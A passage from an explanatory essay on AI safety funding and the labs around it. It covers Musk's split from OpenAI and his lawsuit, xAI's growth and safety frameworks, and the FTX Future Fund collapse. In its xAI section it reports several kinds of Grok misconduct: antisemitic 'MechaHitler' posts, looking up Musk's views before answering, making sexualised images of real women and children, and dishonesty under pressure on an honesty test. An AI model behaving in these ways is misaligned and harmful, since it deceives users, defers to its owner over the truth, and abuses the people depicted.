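Reporters who read the court papers gave a similar account. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes a power struggle in which Musk also wanted to be chief executive and grew frustrated when two co-founders objected that he would have too much power.

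### The departure

After these talks failed, Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". By OpenAI's account, the move would have given OpenAI a $1 billion budget immediately and more later, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. In September, when Musk suggested using Tesla to buy a chip company, Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out a conflict between Tesla's duty to make money for its shareholders and OpenAI's mission, which was supposed to come first.

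On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google unless something dramatic changed. He had considered an initial coin offering, which raises money by selling a new cryptocurrency, but rejected it because it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He could think of only two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI or of AI work at Tesla, and perhaps both. Expanding OpenAI would need far more donations and a stronger board. Unless the situation improved, he would reduce his involvement to almost nothing.

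Brockman replied that evening that the rich people he and the others had spoken to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, because he considered the moral high ground its biggest tool. He also wanted to put more effort into safety, which he believed OpenAI was on course to solve, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

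Musk resigned from the board on 20 February. At a farewell meeting he told the staff to pursue whatever path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. He said he was leaving because of a conflict of interest with Tesla (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). That was true, but the emails suggest that he left mainly because he could not get control and did not think OpenAI could win without him.

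Musk made no quarterly gifts to OpenAI after 2017, although Altman and Brockman had given him the assurances he asked for. When he resigned from the board, he agreed to keep donating and advising, and he later paid just under $10 million more for the offices. About a quarter of his total giving to OpenAI came after he resigned. His last payment was on 14 September 2020.

OpenAI turned to investors within weeks of Musk's departure. In March 2018, Altman described plans for a commercial venture to Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal message whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open research effort so that its members could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". On 31 August, Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new company, and Musk did not reply.

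OpenAI announced the company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It promised to put the mission before profit and to limit what investors could earn. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the limit was more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after investors had reached it. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. In July Microsoft agreed to invest its $1 billion. It became the only supplier of cloud computing to both the company and the nonprofit, and for one year had the exclusive right to sell one of their models.

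### Did Musk's withdrawal push OpenAI into commerce?

Given the sums involved, OpenAI probably could not have stayed a charity even if its donors had kept their promises. Musk is easy to blame because he stopped his main gifts in 2017 and left in 2018, and OpenAI had a profit-making arm by 2019. Most of the figures come from the ruling on FindLaw or from the emails that OpenAI published.

| Amount | What it was |
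|---|---|
| $17 million to $18 million | The most OpenAI expected to spend on expanding its computing in the year from July 2017 |
| $20 million a year | Musk's quarterly gifts, while they lasted |
| $867 million | The part of the $1 billion founding pledge that OpenAI's donors together had not paid by the end of 2020 |
| $1 billion | Microsoft's investment of July 2019 |
| Just under $10 billion | The upper end of what OpenAI thought in 2017 that the hardware for artificial general intelligence would cost |
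| $13 billion | Microsoft's investments of 2019, 2021 and January 2023 together |

Losing Musk's gifts must have hurt in the short run. One year of them would have paid for all the new computing Sutskever wanted for the next year. If Musk had kept giving $5 million a quarter, OpenAI would have received about $30 million more by the time it announced its for-profit arm. But in December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively.

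If Sutskever was right that spending had to grow exponentially, $20 million a year would soon have been too little. Even the entire unpaid part of the founding pledge was less than a tenth of $10 billion. Musk thought OpenAI needed still more, and nine days after Altman's reassuring message he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The full $1 billion pledge would not have covered one year of spending at that rate.

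These were forecasts, and they came from people who wanted to build the most powerful AI first. A nonprofit that did smaller experiments, or worked only on safety, could have run on donations of this size, as MIRI did. The founders chose a goal that no group of donors had ever paid for, and they were probably right that it required investors.

The timing also counts against blaming Musk's withdrawal for OpenAI's move toward a for-profit structure. Brockman proposed a for-profit company in July 2017, two months before Musk threatened to stop his gifts, and Musk was helping to plan it. OpenAI would have become a for-profit company under Musk if the September talks had succeeded, or part of Tesla if it had accepted his next proposal. In the email that ended the September talks, he did offer to continue with a nonprofit, but by the end of January he was calling OpenAI's existing course certain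 failure.

Musk's departure probably also mattered because it removed the person best placed to stop the others. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", and that what they really wanted was for Musk to go. Once he had gone, they could choose their own terms and investor. His exit did not create the need for money, but it may have brought forward the change to a for-profit and helped to decide that Microsoft, not Tesla, would pay for the computers.

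OpenAI lost a patron who cared about AI safety, but he had wanted the same kind of company and more control over it. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have been safer under Musk. Sutskever and Brockman thought giving any one person so much power was one of the dangers OpenAI existed to prevent.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, then dropped the case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. In August he sued again in federal court, where he and xAI eventually made 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI from changing its structure while the case continued, but offered an early trial, according to Fortune's *Judge denies Elon Musk request block OpenAI for profit conversion* (2025).

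The most important remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust exists when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that he had given his money to a nonprofit that would develop AI openly for the public, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a closed company that made them rich. His lawyers called this a "wholesale conversion" of OpenAI in their *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026).

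OpenAI replied that Musk had no right to sue because he had given through a sponsoring charity and then through donor-advised funds, and had taken the tax benefit of giving up control of the money. It also argued that a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust that a donor can enforce, and that its tax filings and audited accounts listed no gifts restricted to more specific purposes.

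In January 2026 the judge let the case go to trial. She relied partly on a 2005 California decision in ruling on Musk's right to sue. In that case, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, which accepted the money but did not appoint anyone qualified. The university argued that only the state's attorney general could enforce the terms, and the court disagreed. However, that donor had set out its conditions in detail, including which university would get the money if the first one did not meet them. Musk's conditions were mostly in emails and conversations, so what he had been promised was a question for the trial.

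Musk's best evidence was Brockman's private notes from 2017. In September Brockman asked what would "take me to $1B". On 6 November, after he and Altman had told Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to it. He wrote that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie", and that it would be wrong to steal the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

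OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted selectively from the journal. It mainly argued that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and had left only when the others refused him full control. The emails from that summer largely support this account, but they do not show that Brockman's later assurances were sincere. Even if Musk was willing to run a for-profit himself, he may have been misled after September about what the others would do without him.

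The trial opened in Oakland in late April. Musk testified first and told the jury that he had given $38 million of "essentially free funding", which the defendants had used to create an $800 billion company. He wanted OpenAI to return to a nonprofit structure and pay damages, which Legum puts at $134 billion and The Next Web (2026) at $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts came without conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

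Both sides focused largely on who was honest. In closing arguments, Musk's lawyer told the jurors that OpenAI could not win unless they trusted Altman. OpenAI's lawyer replied that no document or other witness supported Musk's version, as Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported.

The jury never had to choose between them, because on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). By the time of the verdict, Musk's remaining claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and been unjustly enriched, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

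Deadlines decided the case. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had to show that any harm to Musk had happened before 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first date is three years before he filed the federal suit, and the second is two years before. The third is probably three years before he amended the suit, in November 2024.

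Musk knew a good deal before August 2021. He received the draft terms in 2018 and an advance copy of the announcement in 2019. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". That statement is very hard to reconcile with the idea that he learned of the problem only later.

Some facts favored Musk. The judge had found no evidence that Altman told him how high the profit limit was, or that nearly everything the nonprofit owned had moved to the company. Microsoft's largest investment, $10 billion, came in January 2023, after all three deadlines. As late as October 2022, Altman drafted a reply to a complaint from Musk, agreeing that the situation "feels bad" and offering him shares again. But a person who suspects a wrong usually cannot wait for it to grow much larger before suing. The judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and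 that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

OpenAI won, but the verdict was only about timing, and no court has endorsed its account of 2017. The jury did not decide the main questions of whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk or whether its founders had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. According to Law360, it also did not reach the question about Microsoft or OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

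Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He said the decision would set a precedent for looting charities, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In mid-June, The Next Web still reported only that his lawyers had said they would appeal. In July, MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported a notice of appeal, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

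Musk would find an appeal in the charity case difficult to win, since appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact supported by substantial evidence. Even if he won, the judges would probably order a new trial rather than decide for themselves what OpenAI owed its donors.

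## How a safety donor became a competitor through xAI

### From incorporation to launch

On 9 March 2023 Musk registered X.AI in Nevada, with himself as the only director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, which had distributed his academic grants in 2015, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk was among the first to sign. Reporters found the filing only in mid-April, and eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* noted that he had founded the company in the weeks before signing.

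Musk launched xAI on 12 July, sixteen weeks after the letter and about ten weeks before a six-month pause would have ended. The company's website gave little more than a list of names and a goal, to "understand the true nature of the universe", according to *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023). Musk had hired people from DeepMind and Microsoft. His adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI's dangers. The company released its first model, Grok-1, in November.

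Musk did not break the terms of the letter, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and Grok-1 was weaker. But his signature is poor evidence of restraint, because a pause would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer hired staff, bought chips and trained smaller models. He may still have sincerely wanted a pause. A restriction that also bound his own company would be a better test of his sincerity, and California proposed one the following year.

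### The case for building it himself

Musk had already tried warning people and paying for research. In 2014 he compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in 2017 he asked US state governors to regulate it. None of this slowed the leading companies, and by 2023 Microsoft was funding OpenAI. The people who build an AI system decide how to train it and when to stop, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous and its builders are careless has a reason to want a more careful builder among them. Musk considered Google's co-founder Larry Page "cavalier" about the technology, according to Pastis, and worried that Microsoft had more control over OpenAI than its leaders realised.

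He also believed that giving an AI the goal of understanding the universe would make it safer. In interviews that year he argued that such an AI would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He thought other companies were teaching their models to lie by training them to give politically acceptable answers.

Musk was probably right that the race would go on without him, but joining it could still do harm, because every founder who reasons this way adds another company to the race. OpenAI's founders had used the same argument about Google in 2015, and by 2023 Musk regarded OpenAI as one more careless competitor.

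Joining the race reduces the danger only if the chance that the new lab takes the lead, multiplied by the risk it removes by leading in place of someone less careful, is greater than the risk it adds by making everyone hurry. Suppose a new lab has a one in five chance of leading, and its lead would lower the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points. Joining then removes an average of one percentage point of risk, and it is a mistake if the extra competition adds more than that. A lab that never leads can still do some good by setting an example or supporting better laws, but only if it is more careful than its rivals.

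The argument about truth is weaker. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, defines truth seeking as the pursuit of "what is objectively true about reality" in its June 2026 filing for a stock market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That describes how an AI forms its beliefs, and an AI with accurate beliefs could still have almost any goal. Bostrom's paperclip machine would need a very good understanding of the world. Finding something interesting also doesn't mean treating it well. Biologists find mice interesting but keep them in cages, and an AI whose main goal was knowledge might learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone.

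AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, rejects the idea that a mission to understand the universe promotes safety. A more modest version of Musk's idea is sound, since developers who want to control a model need it to answer honestly, including about what it is doing. Honesty can be tested, and xAI's own results were poor.

### Money, computers and models

Musk found the billions for xAI that he had once told OpenAI it needed. The company raised $6 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $24 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (2024), and by that October was discussing a valuation of about $40 billion. In March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. SpaceX went public on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over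 xAI Omissions* (2026).

SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, made capital investments of $12.7 billion in 2025, $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and $15.8 billion in the second (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The total for those eighteen months, just over $36 billion, is more than three times Sutskever's 2017 estimate of what the hardware for artificial general intelligence would cost. In the first half of 2026, the division spent as much about every seven hours as Musk gave OpenAI in total.

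Most AI companies rent at least some of their computers, but xAI built its own in two groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, which together supply about one gigawatt of computing power. SpaceX says xAI brought the first part of Colossus into service in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, compared with the two years or so that a new 100-megawatt site normally takes. This comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed advantage, because xAI put Colossus inside an existing factory building.

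Grok came close to the best models on some tasks. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (12 August 2026) compares it with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Outside companies ran the tests in the card's table, but Cursor, which ran the first one, had helped develop the model and has since been bought by SpaceX.

| Test | What the model has to do | Grok 4.6 | Best result from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
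| CursorBench 3.2 | Edit software in a programming tool | 70.8% | Lower than Grok |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Complete legal work from client files | 15.8% | 11.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional documents and analyses | 1,753 points | 1,849 points (Claude Opus 5) |
| APEX-SWE | Connect software systems and diagnose faults | 56.4% | 63.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Carry out difficult command-line tasks | 26.0% | 43.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
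| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Finish very long programming projects | 31.9% | 50.0% (Claude Opus 5) |

Grok did well at office and legal work but fell well behind on very long programming projects. The gap may be a little smaller than it looks, because the testers ran Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort and Grok mostly at least one setting lower. Grok 4.7 followed in September. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

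xAI got some of this ability from a rival. At the OpenAI trial, a lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. He replied that AI companies generally distil one another and, when pressed, said "partly", as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* recounts. To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects its answers and trains another model to imitate them. The imitator gains much of the original's ability for far less than it cost to develop. Musk did not say how much xAI had relied on this, so nobody outside the company can tell how far behind Grok would have been otherwise.

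Distillation matters for safety because it shrinks the lead of whoever is in front. A company with a year's lead can spend a few months testing a model and still be ahead, but it is under more pressure to release if rivals can copy its progress within weeks. xAI knows the method works, and its framework from December 2025 describes measures to stop others from distilling its models on a large scale.

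By late 2026 Musk thought he was losing. In March he had said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). That summer, Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* noted that many people ranked it fourth, behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In November Musk reportedly told staff that SpaceX was falling behind and could earn more by renting out its computers than by using them for Grok. He had already renamed an internal chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relays New York Times reporting.

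Musk's main customers are the companies he set out to beat. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing, and Google pays it about $800 million a month. Anthropic's agreements could run until 2029, but either side can end them with 90 days' notice. SpaceX still plans to invest $74 billion in data centres in Arizona and Texas.

Musk's argument depended on his own lab leading the race, or at least influencing the leaders, and that now looks unlikely. His data centres help two of the leaders build and run stronger models, and as far as anyone knows he has no say in how they do it beyond his right to end the contracts. If xAI had never existed, chipmakers would have sold many of the same chips to someone else. But if SpaceX's figures are right, Musk's companies got them running much faster than most buyers could have, and that speed is probably their largest contribution to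 the race.

### Safety promises and tests

xAI started late on safety, though a lab founded because other labs were careless should compare well with them. Its first risk management plan, *RMF Draft* (2025), is dated 10 February 2025 and applied only to future models "not currently in development". The company promised a new version within three months but missed the deadline, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, appeared six weeks after the model, on the same day as the finished risk management plan.

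That plan, which xAI (2025) published on 20 August, covered malicious use and loss of control. For loss of control, xAI relied on an honesty test called MASK. Testers ask a model a question neutrally, then ask again while pressuring it to lie, and compare the answers. xAI would release a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on this test.

Six days later xAI published test results showing that its programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, had failed. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI released the model anyway and did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its own rule. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI argued that the risk was low because the model was worse than Grok 4 at tasks that could help an attacker. It also said that it did not expect people to use a programming model as a general assistant. These are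 reasons for an exception, but xAI made it in the first week and so has not shown that the limit does much to constrain its releases.

The 30 December 2025 version of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) kept the limit on dishonesty and also set one on dangerous knowledge, which allowed a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped write the questions. The framework called loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". This is strange coming from Musk's company, since he gave those scenarios as his reason for worrying about AI. However, "speculative" describes the exact scenarios, and the same document accepts that AI systems might develop harmful values.

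The current framework, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, adds harmful manipulation to the listed dangers, treats cyberattacks more seriously and follows a European code of practice for AI developers. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if the risks are acceptable. But it has removed both numerical limits and no longer names the tests it will use. Critics could catch the company breaking its rule in August 2025 because the rule contained a number, but they would find it much harder to catch a breach now.

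xAI has become better at publishing test results. The Grok 4.6 report includes tests of hacking, biological knowledge, child safety, self-harm and honesty, as well as attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These take up about 11 of its 32 pages of results, and its stated main purpose is to describe what the model can do. SpaceX says Grok 4.7 set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity.

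Independent reviewers have been much less favourable. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices twice a year. xAI came fourth of eight companies in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and seventh of nine in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral.

| Area | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
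|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D | F | C | C+ |
| Risk assessment | D | D- | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | F | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | C | B |
| Information sharing | C | D | B- | B+ |

The institute is not neutral, since it opposes the race to build superintelligence, though it takes no money from xAI or its main rivals. Its July grades came before the Grok 4.6 report, and perhaps too early to give much credit for the new framework. Still, other testers reached similar conclusions about earlier models. Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for its cloud customers, warns that Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly, and more likely to produce harmful content. Microsoft earns money from Grok, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's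 faults.

In May 2026 xAI signed a voluntary agreement to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. This only matched what its competitors were doing, since Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements at the same time and OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part.

### Grok's public failures

In July 2025, a day before xAI released Grok 4, the version of Grok on X posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to the system's instructions. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's posts blocked after the chatbot insulted the country's president. The US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract within days. Field's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to question the contract.

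Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what Musk or the company had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and published them. The fault was harmless compared with the antisemitic posts, but it is awkward for Musk's theory because he had promised an AI that pursued the truth wherever it led.

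A more serious failure followed around the new year. People on X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which Grok posted publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened formal investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that SpaceX, in its draft prospectus that spring, warned investors it might lose access to some markets because of such inquiries. SpaceX also listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode as a business risk, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

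xAI had plenty of warning. In May 2025 Çelebi had already mentioned a report that Grok would remove the clothing from photographs of women when users asked. When Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that advises parents, came out on 22 January, it rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticised its age checks and content moderation.

Offensive output reveals little about whether a future system would escape control, so some people who worry about human extinction consider this sort of failure beside the point. But it does show how xAI handles faults. The company left a known one in a product used by millions of people until governments intervened. If a more capable model had a subtler and more dangerous fault, xAI would need to find it before release and be willing to delay, and so far it has a poor record of doing either.

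### A change of belief or a change of method?

Musk has kept warning about AI. In October 2024, while xAI was raising money, he told a conference in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", and he called it a significant existential threat. In 2026 he told the jury in the OpenAI trial that AI could kill everyone in the worst case. The judge interrupted him and later instructed him not to talk about extinction.

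Musk's support for SB 1047 is better evidence of his concern about AI safety than his warnings, which risked little and may even have helped him recruit. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the California bill would have required its developer to write and follow a safety plan and to keep the ability to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. On 26 August 2024, Musk wrote that it was a tough call but California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

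The bill would have covered xAI, which was then finishing a data centre big enough to train such models, and a new company has fewer lawyers and safety staff to share the work of complying. Rules that slow everyone down could also help a company in fourth place, but Musk could easily have said nothing. His support for the bill was unusual for the head of a leading AI company, and it came more than a year after he had become a competitor.

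So unlike Thiel, he does not seem to have changed his mind about the danger. His preferred response to it also changed less than the 2023 dates suggest. In 2017 he wanted control of OpenAI's planned company, and when he left in 2018 he said he would build advanced AI at Tesla. He was content to pay for other people's work for only about two years. He probably had other motives too. In May 2023 he called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving OpenAI before it took off, which sounds more like regret at missing a success than fear of a catastrophe.

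His belief explains why he wanted to be in the race much better than it explains how he has run xAI since. If fear of AI had guided his decisions there, he would probably have spent heavily on safety research, set strict limits and kept to them. Instead, the company published its plan late, broke it within a week and later removed the numbers. xAI had some chance of leading, but there is little sign that its lead would have made anyone safer. If *r* in the earlier calculation is close to zero, joining the race was a mistake even if it sped the race up only slightly.

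When Musk founded xAI, AI safety organisations lost the prospect of more money from him, but no regular income, since his quarterly gifts to OpenAI had ended more than five years earlier. One per cent of what SpaceX invested in AI in the first half of 2026 would have been about $235 million, some 35 times AI Impacts' estimate of what the whole field spent in 2016. Most of the money SpaceX invested came from investors and lenders who expected a return, so Musk could not have simply given it away. But he became the richest person in the world while saying that AI might kill everyone, and he chose to put his effort and much of his fortune into building it.

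## The FTX collapse and the grants it cancelled

Thiel and Musk moved away from the people they had funded over several years. Bankman-Fried's money vanished in about a week in November 2022.

### $132 million in four months

The FTX Future Fund, part of Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, launched in late February 2022 with a team of four: Nick Beckstead, its chief executive; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion.

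Four people would struggle to read enough proposals to give away that much, so they let others choose through a scheme called regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. These regrantors could back people they knew whom the staff had never heard of. The staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. They paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and gave bigger budgets to those they wanted to see more from. The fund did not publish the list of regrantors, which protected them from a flood of requests but gave an advantage to applicants who already knew one.

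The fund also held an open call. Applicants had three weeks, more than 1,700 applied, and the fund accepted 69 of them, about 4%. The staff chose another 25 projects themselves. The fund published these totals in June 2022:

| How the fund found the project | Grants and investments | Total | Of which AI | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
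| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The fund rounded its figures, so the columns do not add up exactly. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money, because most AI grants came through regranting and averaged about $180,000.

Across all subjects, 119 grants of less than $50,000 came to $2 million, while 41 grants of $500,000 or more came to $109 million. The fund's failure would therefore strand many individuals living on one small grant and a few dozen organisations counting on a large one.

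### Why other totals are larger

The fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item published in December 2022, after the collapse, cites a New York Times report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations.

About $500 million of the $530 million bought shares in the AI company Anthropic, and FTX's administrators later sold those shares. The remainder, roughly $30 million, matches what the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. It also fits the fund's own count of $20 million by mid-June, since the fund kept making grants for several more months. Giving $530 million as the sum that AI safety groups lost therefore overstates FTX's grants to them more than seventeenfold.

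The $30 million may be somewhat low, because the fund classed $34 million of its early grants as support for effective altruism, and part of that money probably helped recruit people into AI safety. According to Kahn, $13.9 million went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million to the grantmaker Longview.

### November 2022

In early November, the news site CoinDesk reported on the close ties between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX had already spent, invested or given away much of it. US prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud.

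The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November. Some accounts give the date as Friday, but *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) had reported the resignations by eight o'clock on Friday morning. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They thought the fund would probably fail to honour many of its grant commitments.

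FTX, Alameda and more than 100 related companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. They filed under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which protects a company from its creditors while it works out how to pay them. Everything the companies owned then belonged to a bankruptcy estate, which its lawyers and managers had to run for the benefit of creditors. Charities still waiting for a promised grant had no priority over other creditors. A grantee with a binding agreement could file a claim as an unsecured creditor, but nobody knew at the time whether anything would be left for such creditors.

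Bankman-Fried's charities paid some grants in instalments, so an organisation could have hired people for a project and received only the first part of the money. This happened outside AI safety too. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, had a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation to report on pandemics. It received one payment in February 2022, but the foundation put the payments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold. ProPublica told its staff it would fund the work from other sources.

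Individuals had less to fall back on. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters investigation, described researchers at leading universities who never got the money they were promised and others who were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. A Cambridge doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science had to drop out, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

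Our World in Data, a research organisation that publishes statistics on global problems, avoided all this because its trustees made their own checks and turned down the Future Fund's offer of $7.5 million. Few small AI safety groups had a board with the time to investigate a donor so thoroughly, or enough support from other donors to afford to refuse.

### Open Philanthropy's response

Open Philanthropy was the stranded grantees' most obvious hope, but that same week its *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* announced a pause of about a month on most new "longtermist" funding commitments. Longtermist grants aim to improve the distant future, and at Open Philanthropy they covered AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy would still honour existing commitments, make some small or urgent grants, and pay what its core grantees needed to avoid costly disruption.

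Open Philanthropy also expected to raise its standard for funding projects. With the Future Fund gone, more groups would apply to it, so it would have to refuse a larger share. Its capital had also fallen over the previous year, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped. The field's two largest sources of money had weakened at the same time, though Open Philanthropy still planned to spend billions of dollars on these areas over the coming decades.

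Several readers of the announcement thought Open Philanthropy should spend more, at least for a year or so. They argued that each additional dollar should now do more good than before, because the researchers, their ideas and the Future Fund's assessments of them were still there and only the money was missing. Others replied that FTX's approval did not prove a project was worth funding, and that weaker projects should get perhaps three months' money to wind down. The two views are compatible, because Open Philanthropy could spend more and still have to raise its bar for grants if the increase was smaller than the funding lost from FTX.

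Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from affected grantees in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. People could apply if they had never received their committed funds, or if they had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. The form was short, and one applicant reported being told to submit the proposal already sent to the Future Fund and not to write anything new. Open Philanthropy promised to take the value of stability into account, but it would judge applicants by its new, higher bar and expected to reject some, possibly a sizeable fraction. It also asked other donors who might contribute more than $250,000 to get in touch.

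One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy should also promise to cover any money grantees had to return. That could have cost little if few demands for repayment succeeded, and it would have let grantees get on with their work. But lawyers often don't sue defendants they think can't pay, and a guarantee from a rich foundation would remove that reason not to sue. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer such a guarantee.

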